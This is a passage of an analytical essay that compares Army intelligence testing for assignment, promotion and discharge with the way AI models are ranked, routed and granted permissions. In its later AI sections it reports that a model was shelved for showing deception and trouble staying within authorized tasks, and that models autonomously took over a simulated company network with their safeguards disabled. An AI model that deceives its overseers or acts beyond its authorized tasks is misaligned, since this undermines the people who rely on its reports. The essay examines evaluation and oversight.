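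More jobs increase the gain, but with diminishing returns. Going from two jobs to ten nearly triples it, while going from ten to twenty adds only about a fifth. The formula also assumes equal validity in every job, so it does not cover the case of the signaller and the driver. *G* matters again if the organization can reject applicants, because people with a low general level are likely to do badly in all the jobs. A general score is therefore useful for deciding whom to accept, even when it doesn't help assign them to jobs.

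*Selecting predictors for maximizing the classification efficiency of a battery* describes a later simulation that tested these ideas. The researchers generated artificial scores from the results of Project A, an Army study of tests and soldiers' performance, then assigned the simulated recruits to jobs as well as the predictions allowed. Potential performance rose when they added tests and when they chose tests for their ability to predict differences between jobs.

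Another set of simulations for the Army suggests that how an organization combines test scores can matter more than how many tests it gives. Weighting the existing tests to predict each job separately raised average predicted performance by 133 percent over the Army's own composites. Adding all 20 of Project A's experimental measures raised it by a further 29 percent with 18 jobs. The actual gains could differ, because a soldier might dislike his assignment, leave early or get a poor instructor.

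### From one Army score to several

The Army also moved, though slowly, from one general score to separate scores for different kinds of work. In the Second World War it again relied on a general test, the Army General Classification Test, which Zeidner and Drucker say it gave to more than nine million soldiers. They date the change to separate scores, known as differential classification, to the 1950s.

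Army recruits today take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. Four of its tests, covering vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and mathematics, make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test score, which helps decide whether a person may enlist. Other combined scores, for areas such as clerical work and mechanical maintenance, help decide which jobs are open to that person. A recruit can qualify to enlist and to work as a clerk but miss the minimum score for a mechanic's job.

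The Army uses a general score to decide whether to accept someone and more specific scores to decide where he goes, which fits Brogden's analysis well. This division also weakens the argument from cost, since a recruit takes one battery of tests and the Army calculates all the scores from it. Separate ratings did not require separate examinations in 1918 either.

The composites still share tests and correlate strongly, so they separate people less sharply than their names suggest. The Army also has to consider vacancies and what a recruit is willing to do. Its use of several scores suggests that it found one score inadequate for assignment, but that alone does not show how much better soldiers perform than they would if assigned by a single score.

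### Routing work between AI models

A soldier can fill only one post, so an officer who sends his best man to the signallers has to find someone else to drive. A company can run many copies of an AI model, so it can use the top-ranked one for every job unless price, speed or capacity prevents it. Without those limits, separate scores are worth having only if other models do better on some of the work.

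A router is a program that tries to exploit such differences by sending each request to the model most likely to handle it well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing systems on results from 33 models and 21 sets of tasks, nearly 400,000 model answers in all. They compared the routers with three simple policies:

- choosing a model at random for each request
- always using the best single model, meaning the one that turned out to have the highest average accuracy
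- always choosing a model that answered correctly, if there was one, which is possible only in hindsight

Among 20 small models of similar size, none was best at everything. Intern-S1-mini or Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, Qwen-Coder or Fin-R1 led in programming, and other models led in logic and in recognizing emotions. Routing tasks to different models could therefore be useful.

The routers made limited use of it. Several recent ones, including the commercial service OpenRouter, failed to beat the best single model or to reliably match its accuracy at a lower cost. These results come from the part of the study that used 13 leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, with widely varying abilities and prices. A company that used a general ranking to pick the best of those models would have done about as well as with some purpose-built routers.

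That baseline is demanding, because Li and colleagues chose the best single model after seeing all the results. A company choosing in advance might pick the wrong one. On the other hand, one of their measures can make routing look better than it is. It calculates the router's gain on each set of tasks as

*gain = router's accuracy ÷ best single model's accuracy − 1*

and then averages the gains. Suppose a router scores 20 percent on a hard set and 70 percent on an easy one, while the best single model scores 10 and 80. Both average 45 percent. The router's gains are +100 percent and −12.5 percent, which average to about +44 percent. A reader who wants to know how many more requests a router would answer correctly should look at average accuracy instead.

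The best routers for the small models performed about equally well, and one worked mainly by grouping similar requests, without training a neural network. Their accuracy was close to what a much simpler policy achieves by giving each set of tasks to the model that does best on that set. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from broad distinctions, such as between mathematics and programming. The Army's composites for clerical and mechanical work make distinctions about as broad.

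Routers did badly on the 11.9 percent of test requests that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. Two leading routers got 24.6 and 23.2 percent of these requests right. Choosing a model at random would have got at most 15 percent right, so the routers had learned something, but they usually failed to pick a model that answered correctly.

Probably no router could eliminate all of that shortfall. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7 percent of the time. The hindsight policy would count that lucky guess as a success, so the true limit on routing is below the hindsight figure.

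Li and colleagues also found that adding more models brought diminishing returns and that a carefully chosen subset could do substantially better. A company that assembles a team of models, the AI counterpart of building units, may get several that fail on the same requests if it picks them from the top of a general ranking. A lower-ranked model with different strengths could add more than another model nearly identical to the leader.

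### General rankings and specific traits

Public rankings of the leading models show the same pattern. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, but it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, a test that requires a model to combine evidence from long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2 percent on that test, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

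The tied models also differed in price. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task on the general index. A buyer who saw only the shared score of 53 would have missed both differences. The firm has since moved closer to the Army's approach by publishing indices for particular capabilities and industries beside the general one, including a finance and accounting index built from five tests.

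Willingness to guess is a trait that a general index can easily hide. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions and allows a model to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. The three measures on this one test had three different leaders in the autumn of 2026:

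| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of questions answered correctly) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Net score (right answers count for a model, wrong ones against it) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

The net score appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11 percent hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59 percent correctly and 5 percent wrongly.

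Which of the two models to use depends on the job. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a writer who wants leads to check, but it is unlikely to be true for a pharmacist who wants a dose. The net score is based on one such judgment, that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

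In November 2026 Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI had the second-ranked model on the Intelligence Index. It also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, run at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The October figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent. A company that needs a model to admit when it does not know something would learn much more from this rate than from the general ranking. A low rate is not enough to recommend a model, however, because one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

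The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to a company's actual assignments. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

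Claude Fable 5.2 also ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index that month, so a company that chose by the general ranking would have picked the model that completed the most freelance projects of the three. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had equal scores, but those scores don't show whether they succeeded on the same projects. If they did, it would hardly matter which of the two a company used. If they succeeded on entirely different projects, a router that always chose the right one for each project would complete about 42 percent, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.2 did alone.

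## Promotion: does a high score justify more responsibility?

Promoting a soldier or a model usually removes some supervision and makes mistakes more serious. A company that asks Claude Fable 5.2 to draft a report can discard a bad draft, but if it lets the model send reports to clients without review, a bad one may do harm before anyone notices. The new position may also require qualities that the earlier one did not test.

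### Choosing officers in the First World War

The Army's practice roughly matched Yerkes's cautious wording about promotion. Warne and colleagues report that the Army promoted nobody just for scoring highly, though a low score could sometimes keep a man from promotion. The rating therefore worked as a minimum, and a sergeant with an A who wanted a commission still had to show that he could lead.

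The ratings also came too late to influence many of the choices. The War Department trained most new combat officers in a series of officers' training schools, and Coumbe and colleagues say that it did not draw mainly on enlisted men until the third series. Civilians who applied to the earlier schools had no Army test grade. Many of the commissioned officers the psychologists tested must already have held their commissions when they took the test.

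In the officer training detachment at Camp Devens, Massachusetts, 62 percent of the men had an A, according to Echterbecker, compared with 4 or 5 percent of all soldiers. The officers who chose these men may have looked at their grades or simply preferred educated men, who tended to score well. The figure doesn't show whether the men with high scores went on to succeed in training.

Brigham compared Alpha scores with success in the camps, but instructors there judged candidates largely on how fast they learned, which Alpha predicted well.

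Even a score that predicted performance only moderately well could have improved on some of the alternatives. Coumbe and colleagues write that in many of the technical and professional branches, political influence, personal connections and chance determined who received a commission.

### The medical officers

The Medical Corps gave most of its commissions directly to civilian doctors, based on age, professional certification and experience. After the war, Cobb and Yerkes studied the records of 2,507 of these officers. They concluded that "intelligence is highly correlated with rank in the Medical Corps" and gave the Medical Department credit for it, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

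| | Lieutenants | Captains | Majors and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of officers | 1,501 | 863 | 143 |
| Median Alpha score, as published | 128 | 134 | 149 |
| Median recalculated from the published distribution | 127 | 130 | 147 |
| Share scoring 130 or more | 47% | 49% | 73% |
| Median years of medical experience | 7.7 | 15.8 | 17.7 |

The published median scores rise with each rank, but the distribution of scores printed beside them puts the captains' median about four points below the published figure. By the recalculated figures, captains scored hardly better than lieutenants, and nearly all the rise is between captains and the small group above them. The correlation between rank and score is only about 0.1 when the three ranks are numbered 1, 2 and 3.

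The link between score and rank would probably be stronger among men of the same age. Among officers of all branches, the median score fell from 133 for men in their thirties to 125 for men in their forties, yet the majors scored higher than the lieutenants even though they were probably older.

Even a strong link between score and rank would not show that able men made better majors. The rank at which a doctor entered the Army depended mainly on his age, experience and civilian earnings, so many of the majors had never been promoted by an Army superior.

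Cobb and Yerkes also provide more direct evidence on promotion. Among specialists in diseases of the eye, ear, nose and throat, the 35 whom the Army had promoted had higher median scores on all eight parts of Alpha than the 140 with no known promotion. The gap was small in arithmetic (11.7 against 11.4) and larger in the test of synonyms and antonyms (29.5 against 25.9). The comparison covers only one specialty with few promoted men and does not adjust for age or experience. The result could mean that the Army promoted abler doctors or that it promoted better-educated ones.

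A promotion board could have learned much of this without the test, because a doctor's record already listed his medical school. The median score was 119 for graduates of medical schools that required only one year of college and 154 for graduates of those that required more than three years.

The study has no good measure of how well these men practiced medicine, since Cobb and Yerkes had set aside the unreliable Scott ratings. They printed four officers' cards, but four cards chosen to illustrate contrasts could not establish a correlation between Alpha scores and Scott ratings. The officers scored 140, 127, 48 and 19 on Alpha, and their first Scott ratings were 97, 69, 48 and 45 respectively. In their latest ratings, the top two had changed places.

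The doctors' civilian earnings are the nearest thing to an outside criterion. Among 1,531 officers, earnings correlated with Alpha scores at 0.06. Cobb and Yerkes suspected that differences in experience were hiding a stronger relationship, so they repeated the calculation for doctors with 10 to 14 years of practice and then for 88 doctors with exactly 12 years. The correlations were 0.08 and 0.07. Experience correlated with earnings at 0.25.

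Surgeons had the highest median income of any specialty, $5,666, and a median Alpha score of 127. Specialists in mental and nervous diseases earned less, $3,312, but had a higher median score, 143. Income depends on the market for a specialty and on where a doctor practices, so it is a poor measure of medical skill. Still, promoting doctors by their Alpha scores would have required some evidence that higher scorers were better doctors, which this study did not provide.

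Cobb and Yerkes nevertheless thought the Corps should have used intelligence tests, together with professional examinations, to eliminate its weakest men. They predicted that its intellectual standing would then have compared well with that of the Army's other professional groups. The prediction is almost certainly true, because removing low scorers always raises the average. If the Corps had dropped everyone who scored below 100, about a fifth of the group, its median would have risen from 129 to about 138, close to the infantry officers' 140, but a higher median would not by itself show that patients received better care.

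### The minimum of 110

Before the Second World War, the Army examined would-be officers on academic subjects and general intelligence, and measured each man against a fixed standard. When war came, it replaced these examinations with the Army General Classification Test, which compared each man with other soldiers. Coumbe and colleagues say the Army chose this test only because nothing better was available.

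The Army chose its minimum score of 110 to fill its places, so meeting it was little evidence of fitness to lead. There were also signs that the minimum was low. Cancian (2016) reports in *Officers Are Less Intelligent* that the Marine Corps required 120, and that most of the men who failed at the Army's Officer Candidate School had scored between 110 and 115. If scores followed a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, only about 27 percent of the men who met the minimum scored in that range. If candidates' scores were distributed the same way, men in that range failed at least 2.7 times as often as the other candidates.

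That does not make 115 the right minimum. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates failed, including 160 of the 265 men in the lowest band, and the other 105 men in that band became officers. A minimum of 115 would have prevented the 160 failures but also excluded the 105 officers. An army with plenty of applicants would probably accept that, while one short of lieutenants might not. The number of officers needed is therefore a legitimate reason to move the minimum, as long as nobody later mistakes the minimum for a finding about ability.

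The Army kept using the minimum score of 110 long after the shortage ended. Coumbe and colleagues report that Officer Candidate School dropped its other mental test in the mid-1980s and required only a 110 on a general technical score from the enlisted tests. In 2016, Cancian still gave the Army's minimum as 110.

In the Second World War, college graduates could enter officer training without taking the test. The Army accepted the degree as evidence of ability, just as a company might accept a developer's reputation in place of its own tests.

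After the war the Army began to check its selection methods against results. *Validation of Male Officer Candidate School Selection Instruments (1949)* compared candidates' scores with whether they graduated. Researchers had weighted these measures to match soldiers' ratings of one another, using men who were eligible for the school but had not entered it. The Army provisionally adopted the measures on that basis and used them to select officers before checking them on actual candidates.

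The Army also changed the job it was selecting for. Before the war it looked for men with the intellect to become field-grade officers, meaning majors and colonels. Afterward it looked for lieutenants who could lead a platoon and wanted a military career. A candidate could be excellent by one of these standards and mediocre by the other. Later research on officer programs found that commitment to an Army career was highest at middling test scores and lower at both ends, so a very high score may be a mild warning that an officer will not stay.

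### Project A

In the 1980s, the Army's Project A finally measured ability, temperament and several kinds of performance in the same soldiers. It grew out of research Congress had ordered on how well enlistment tests predicted job performance. In *Project A Validity Results*, McHenry, Hough and colleagues (1990) analyzed data from 4,039 enlisted soldiers in nine jobs.

The researchers divided performance into five parts. They measured technical skill with practical exercises and written tests of job knowledge. They measured effort, leadership and discipline largely through ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, and through records of awards and punishments. The soldiers had also taken cognitive tests and filled in questionnaires about their temperament and interests. The table shows the average correlation between each set of predictors and each part of performance, corrected for the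 narrower range of ability among soldiers the Army had already accepted.

| Part of performance | Cognitive tests | Temperament | Vocational interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill in the soldier's own job | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| General soldiering skill | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Effort and leadership | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Personal discipline | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Fitness and military bearing | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

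Cognitive tests accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in technical skill but less than 3 percent of the variance in discipline. A sergeant who used the scores would have done well at finding his best technicians, but little better than chance at deciding whom to trust with a key to the armory.

Some of this contrast comes from the way the researchers measured performance. Written tests of ability naturally agree with written tests of job knowledge, and supervisors' ratings contain more error than test scores do. But that error would lower every correlation in the bottom three rows, and the temperament questionnaire had higher correlations there than in the top two, so it must have picked up something that the cognitive tests missed.

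Adding temperament to the cognitive tests raised the correlation with effort and leadership from 0.31 to 0.42, and the correlation with discipline from 0.16 to 0.35, but hardly changed the correlation with technical skill. An army that wants to promote technicians into leadership would therefore gain a good deal from measuring temperament too.

The questionnaire might work less well for real promotion decisions. These soldiers took it for research and had little to gain by describing themselves as hardworking and dependable, whereas a candidate for sergeant could gain a promotion by it. The soldiers studied were also enlisted, so their "leadership" mostly meant helping and guiding others of similar rank.

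Supervisors' opinions are also limited, because even a careful supervisor could miss how someone treats peers and subordinates. The think tank CNAS (2025), discussing how the Army should choose commanders, asks whether an officer with an excellent reputation among superiors might be untrustworthy with peers or abusive to subordinates.

### When a higher score calls for tighter limits

In Project A, the Army could infer little about soldiers' discipline from their skill, but more skill was still good. With AI models, a higher score can itself be a reason for more caution. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in.

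The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). The network is hardened against attack, and its builders did not plant a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

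The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The testers also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do if those safeguards fail, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

The result gives a security manager a strong argument for promotion. A company could have such a model attack a copy of its own network for the price of a few hours' work by a consultant, and then fix what it found. But an attacker might also pay about $168, which matters when deciding whether to give everyone the same unrestricted model. The institute said its findings supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models for cyber risk.

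A general ranking would have given little indication of how differently the two models performed against Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although Sol trailed by only six points on Artificial Analysis's general index.

A weak model can be worth releasing when a model with a better score is not. In an invented example, one user in 10,000 is an attacker. The weak model is worth $10 to each honest user and useless to the attacker, so releasing it to 10,000 people yields a benefit of about $100,000. A stronger model is worth $100 to each honest user but lets the attacker do $2 million of damage. Releasing it produces a net loss of about $1 million, even though 9,999 users are better off than with the weak model.

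Now suppose the developer checks applicants and turns away nine in ten attackers without losing any honest users. The expected damage falls to $200,000, and the stronger model produces a net benefit of about $800,000. Its score is the same in both cases. The decision depends on who can use the model and how much harm they could do, which a capability test doesn't measure.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an arrangement of this kind. The two products are the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. To decide which customers should get which version, Anthropic needs to know how well Fable's safeguards resist attempts to get around them and how reliably the application process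 for Mythos keeps out people with bad intentions, neither of which a score for the underlying model could show.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use one composite rating for every decision, because a test's weight can be positive for one decision and negative for another.

| What the test measures | A higher score is a reason to | It can also be a reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at breaking into networks | Let the model test a company's defenses | Restrict who can use it |
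| Knowledge of dangerous viruses | Give it work in a vaccine laboratory | Restrict who can use it |
| Ability to work for days without help | Give it larger projects | Monitor it more closely |
| Staying within authorized tasks | Give it more permissions | — |

Giving network skill a positive weight in the composite score favors the most dangerous model for the widest release. A negative weight would steer a security team away from the model it most needs. A weight of zero avoids both mistakes but discards the information about network skill.

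### A separate threshold for each risk

Developers have mostly dealt with this by keeping dangerous capabilities out of the average. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set separate "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each of three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached High in any area needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set separate levels for each danger, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

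These rules resemble the multiple-hurdle rule, except that crossing a risk threshold adds requirements for a model's release, whereas passing a hurdle moved a sergeant closer to a commission.

Setting the thresholds still requires judgment about how much help with an attack is too much and which safeguards are sufficient, and a company that wants to release a model has a stake in those judgments. But separate thresholds make it harder to hide one serious danger behind several reassuring results.

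A model can also fall short because of its conduct. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

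Both faults matter more after a promotion. A user who checks every step can catch a model that goes beyond its instructions, but one who reads only the final report may miss this, particularly if the report is deceptive. OpenAI's decision treated good conduct as a separate requirement, much as an army might refuse to promote a brilliant soldier with a bad disciplinary record.

The decision also meant giving up a planned release, which suggests that the requirement was real. OpenAI's next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That month, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The episode does not show that the alignment tests catch every model with these faults.

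### How much capability is enough

A defender of test scores can accept all of this and reply that responsibility still requires ability. An honest model that cannot find a flaw in a network is no use to a security team, and a loyal lieutenant who misreads a map can get his platoon killed. Cancian makes this argument about Marine officers. If leadership and fitness were all a junior officer needed, he writes, experienced sergeants could command the platoons. But even an infantry platoon commander has to program radios and work out target locations for artillery.

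He supports the argument with results from The Basic School, the six-month course for new Marine officers. Scores on the general test correlated at 0.75 with academic grades there and at 0.65 with total grades, which also include military skills and leadership. Both correlations are high for any selection test.

Cancian then infers a correlation of 0.6 with the nonacademic part of the course, which is probably too high. Treating 0.65 as a weighted average of the academic and nonacademic correlations, with academic work counting for a third of the total, gives this figure. But that calculation is correct only if academic and nonacademic grades are perfectly correlated. If they correlate at 0.5, the figure for nonacademic work is just under 0.5. Ability would still matter a good deal outside the classroom, though leadership is only one part of that work, and performance in a course may differ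 from performance in war.

The evidence supports requiring a minimum level of ability better than it supports promoting whoever scores highest. Cancian himself warns that too strict a minimum could lead the Army to overlook leadership qualities that are harder to measure. Among soldiers who have the ability a job requires, the Army might gain more by looking for discipline or leadership than for another ten points on the test.

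Another reason to choose an AI model with only the abilities a job needs is that extra abilities can add risk. A company that wants contracts summarized gains nothing from a model's skill at breaking into networks, but it takes on some risk if the model can reach its systems. If two models summarize equally well, the one with less of that skill may be the better choice.

When a job does need a dangerous skill, the evidence of good conduct has to be stronger the more damage that skill could do. Expected harm is the probability of misconduct multiplied by the damage it would do. If a new model could do ten times as much damage as the old one, its probability of misconduct has to be ten times lower to keep the expected harm the same. Showing this also takes a longer trial. About 300 tasks without a failure were enough to support a misconduct rate below 1 percent, but a rate below 0.1 percent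 takes about 3,000.

A company that cannot run 3,000 trials can reduce the possible damage instead. It could let the model read its network settings but not change them, or have it work on a copy of the network. It could then extend the model's permissions as evidence accumulates.

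## Removal: does a low score justify discharge or withdrawal?

A company that gives a model too many permissions will probably notice the model's errors and can take the permissions back. A wrong removal is much harder to notice. The Army, for example, could not find out how a man it had sent home would have served.

Three of the purposes in the 1920 handbook concern men whose place in the Army was in doubt: those who caused trouble, those in development battalions and those with very low ability.

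### From the group test to a medical officer

A low score on a group test led first to more testing:

1. A man who did badly on Alpha took Beta, in case the trouble was his English.
2. A man who did badly on Beta took an individual examination.
3. If the examiner found a mental deficiency, or thought the man needed a psychiatric examination, he referred him to the camp psychiatrist.
4. If the examiner thought the man unfit for any duty, he recommended a discharge to the medical officers, who could accept or reject the advice.

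Warne and colleagues report that men who failed Alpha often did much better on Beta. If the Army had discharged men for a low Alpha score alone, it would have lost many whose main difficulty was reading English.

The individual examination required more skill from the examiner than the group tests did. According to The Military Psychologist (2026), the Army's school for examiners required 365 hours of instruction on its intelligence tests. It also offered advanced training on men who faked low ability and on dealing with soldiers who had intellectual disabilities.

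Yoakum and Yerkes wrote in the handbook that examiners reported no man as "feeble-minded" without a detailed individual examination. But many men who failed Beta never had one, because the camps lacked staff and space. If the examiners kept to their rule, they could not have recommended those men for discharge. The shortage would then have kept some unfit men in the Army without causing fit men to be discharged.

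The group score did not separate the men the Army kept from those it considered removing, because the grades D− and E covered the same scores. An examiner judged which low scorers would join a regiment and which would go before a medical officer.

### Recommendations and discharges

Yerkes counted the examiners' recommendations between April 27 and November 30, 1918:

| Recommendation | Men | Share of men tested |
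|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 7,749 | 0.5% |
| Labor battalion | 9,871 | 0.6% |
| Development battalion | 9,432 | 0.6% |
| Total | 27,052 | About 1.7% |

The 1920 handbook gives slightly higher totals of more than 7,800, 10,014 and 9,487.

These figures count recommendations, and Yerkes does not say alongside them how many the Army carried out, so they do not establish how many men it discharged for low intelligence. Later writers have often confused the recommendations with what the Army did. Warne and colleagues write that 0.50 percent of the men "were discharged", which matches Yerkes's percentage for recommendations. Behavioral Scientist correctly describes about 8,000 men as recommended for discharge, but then says that the Army assigned another 19,000 to labor and noncombat battalions, which is almost exactly the total for Yerkes's other two recommendations.

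Psychiatrists' figures do not settle the matter either. In *Applicability of the Findings of the Neuro-Psychiatric Examinations in the Army* (1920), Pearce Bailey, who headed the Army division in which Yerkes first worked, put mental defect at 6 per 1,000 drafted men. His rate is close to the psychologists' 5 per 1,000, but psychiatrists also found cases of their own, so the men counted in the two rates may have overlapped only partly.

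Yerkes's other figures show that a low mental age did not automatically lead to removal. In the same months, examiners reported 45,653 men with a mental age under ten. Even if all 27,052 recommendations were for men in this group, at least 18,600 of these men, or about 41 percent, received none of the three kinds of recommendation.

The rate of recommendations also rose during 1918. Yerkes reported that October that, of the 600,000 men tested by July 1, examiners had recommended slightly more than 0.25 percent for discharge and about 0.5 percent for labor or development units. Subtracting those men from the later totals gives nearly 0.6 percent and about 1.5 percent for men tested from July 1 onward. The tests had hardly changed. The later recruits may have been less able, the examiners may have become stricter, or the Army may have had more places to send such men. If either of the last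 two explanations is right, a man's chance of staying in his regiment depended partly on when he arrived.

The standard for discharge was far lower than the standards psychologists used to label civilians. Behavioral Scientist notes that about half the recruits tested at or below the level of "moron", a term psychologists then used for adults with a mental age of about eight to twelve. If the army had discharged all of them, it would have lost about half its recruits instead of 0.5 percent.

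### The dispute over Beta

Most of the men in danger of discharge had probably taken Beta, so it matters whether a low Beta score meant low ability. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a popular history of attempts to rank people by intelligence, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that it did not. He thought the conditions frightened and confused the men, the time limits were too short, and some of the pictures were culturally biased.

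New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests* reprints part of his account. In the picture test, the examiner pointed to a drawing of a hand with a missing finger and told a demonstrator to "fix it". After a few such examples, the men had three minutes to work on their own. If a man was doing nothing, an orderly pointed to his page and told him to "fix them". A man who had never taken a written test could easily have found this bewildering.

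Gould gave Beta to 53 of his students at Harvard. Only 12 finished the test of matching symbols to digits, and 18 finished the number-checking test. He also concluded that the many soldiers who scored zero on some parts had not understood the instructions.

Warne and colleagues answered Gould partly by citing the Army's records. The psychologists had tried out the instructions on soldiers with varied schooling and English, and assistants could give brief help in foreign languages during the test. Zero scores were less common than Gould implied. On average, about 5 percent of men scored zero on a given part of Beta, though this figure comes from men who could read well enough to take Alpha too. Among all Beta examinees, 4 percent had total scores below 10 points.

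Their most useful evidence on language compares men with equal schooling. Among white draftees with a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born. Among those with an eighth-grade education, the foreign-born median was only 1.9 points lower. If the instructions had especially confused the foreign-born, they should have scored lower than they did. But a man who left school after fourth grade in Italy may have done so for different reasons than one who left in Ohio, so the comparison does not rule out some effect of language.

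Warne and colleagues also repeated Gould's experiment with psychology students at a university that admits nearly all applicants. They showed a video of the Army's instructions and kept the original time limits, and 205 students completed every part. The researchers acknowledged that they already had a low opinion of Gould's book. To limit bias, they registered their planned analyses after collecting the data but before analyzing it.

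The results were mixed:

- The new students did worse than Gould's. About 14 percent earned an A, compared with 58 percent at Harvard. Warne and colleagues had predicted that their students would do at least as well.
- More of Gould's students finished three of the seven parts, and more of the new students finished two. The other two parts showed no clear difference, so Gould had probably given the test fairly.
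- Total scores correlated at 0.38 with the students' reported scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, and at 0.14 with their reported college grades.
- A model with one general ability fitted the scores, but a model with two abilities fitted them equally well.
- The reliability of the total score, meaning how consistently its parts measured the same thing, was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

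The low reliability is less damaging than it looks, because college students vary much less in ability than draftees did. The general factor was much stronger among the draftees. The factor loadings that Warne and colleagues report for 693 draftees imply a reliability of about 0.9, if each part of the test has equal weight.

A more serious limitation for decisions about discharge is that the replication included nobody like the men at risk of removal. No student received a grade below C−, and only five received that grade. A test that ranks college students sensibly may still fail to distinguish a man who cannot reason from one who does not know what the examiner wants.

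Warne and colleagues report that the Army's psychologists thought nobody could tell from the test alone whether a man with a very low score lacked ability or had misunderstood the instructions. The evidence suggests that Beta measured intelligence for most men, but a very low score was still a poor reason to discharge a man rather than examine him individually.

People later used the Army results for a kind of exclusion that involved no second examination. Gould argued that average scores by nationality influenced the debate that led to the Immigration Restriction Act of 1924. Other scholars think he misstated the tests' role. Whatever their influence, the averages could not show whether a particular immigrant lacked ability.

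### Why most low scorers may be fit

When few men are unfit, even an accurate test will flag more fit men than unfit ones. The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition a test looks for. The numbers in this example are illustrative, although a base rate of 0.5 percent is close to Bailey's figure.

Suppose 5,000 of a million recruits are unfit for any service. A group test catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of fit men. Everyone flagged then takes a second, independent examination, which catches 95 percent of the unfit men in this group and wrongly flags 2 percent of the fit ones.

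| Stage | Unfit men flagged | Fit men flagged | Share of flagged men who are unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group test | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |
| Second examination | 4,275 | 995 | 81% |

If the Army discharged everyone the group test flagged, about eleven of every twelve discharges would be mistakes. The second examination prevents nearly all of those mistakes but misses another 225 unfit men.

Multiplying odds gives the same answer. Before any test, the odds that a man is unfit are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199. A positive result multiplies those odds by the rate at which the test flags unfit men divided by the rate at which it flags fit ones:

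*(1 ÷ 199) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) × (0.95 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 4.3*

Odds of 4.3 to 1 equal a probability of about 81 percent. To match that by itself, a group test that caught 90 percent of unfit men could wrongly flag only about one in 950 fit men.

The calculation assumes that a fit man who failed the group test is no more likely than any other fit man to fail the second examination. But poor English, illness or fear could easily make him fail both. If the second examination wrongly flagged 20 percent of the fit men who had failed the group test, instead of 2 percent, 9,950 fit men would be flagged twice, and only about 30 percent of all the men flagged twice would be unfit. The Army reduced this risk by using puzzles and gestures for men who spoke no English. However, an examiner who knew a man's low grade might have expected him to fail and judged him accordingly.

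Even if 81 percent of the men who fail twice are unfit, discharging all of them may not be justified. The policy removes 4,275 unfit men and 995 fit ones, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly discharging a fit man does less than about 4.3 times as much harm as keeping an unfit one. That might be true if an unfit man would endanger his platoon, but probably not if he would look after horses in Kansas.

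Going by the Army's own numbers, examiners appear to have cleared many of the men they tested individually. They gave more than 83,000 individual examinations during the whole program and reported 7,749 men for discharge after April 1918, about one for every eleven examinations. Warne and colleagues say that most men went to regular duty after individual testing. These figures do not show how often the examiners were right.

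### Development battalions and the value of a trial

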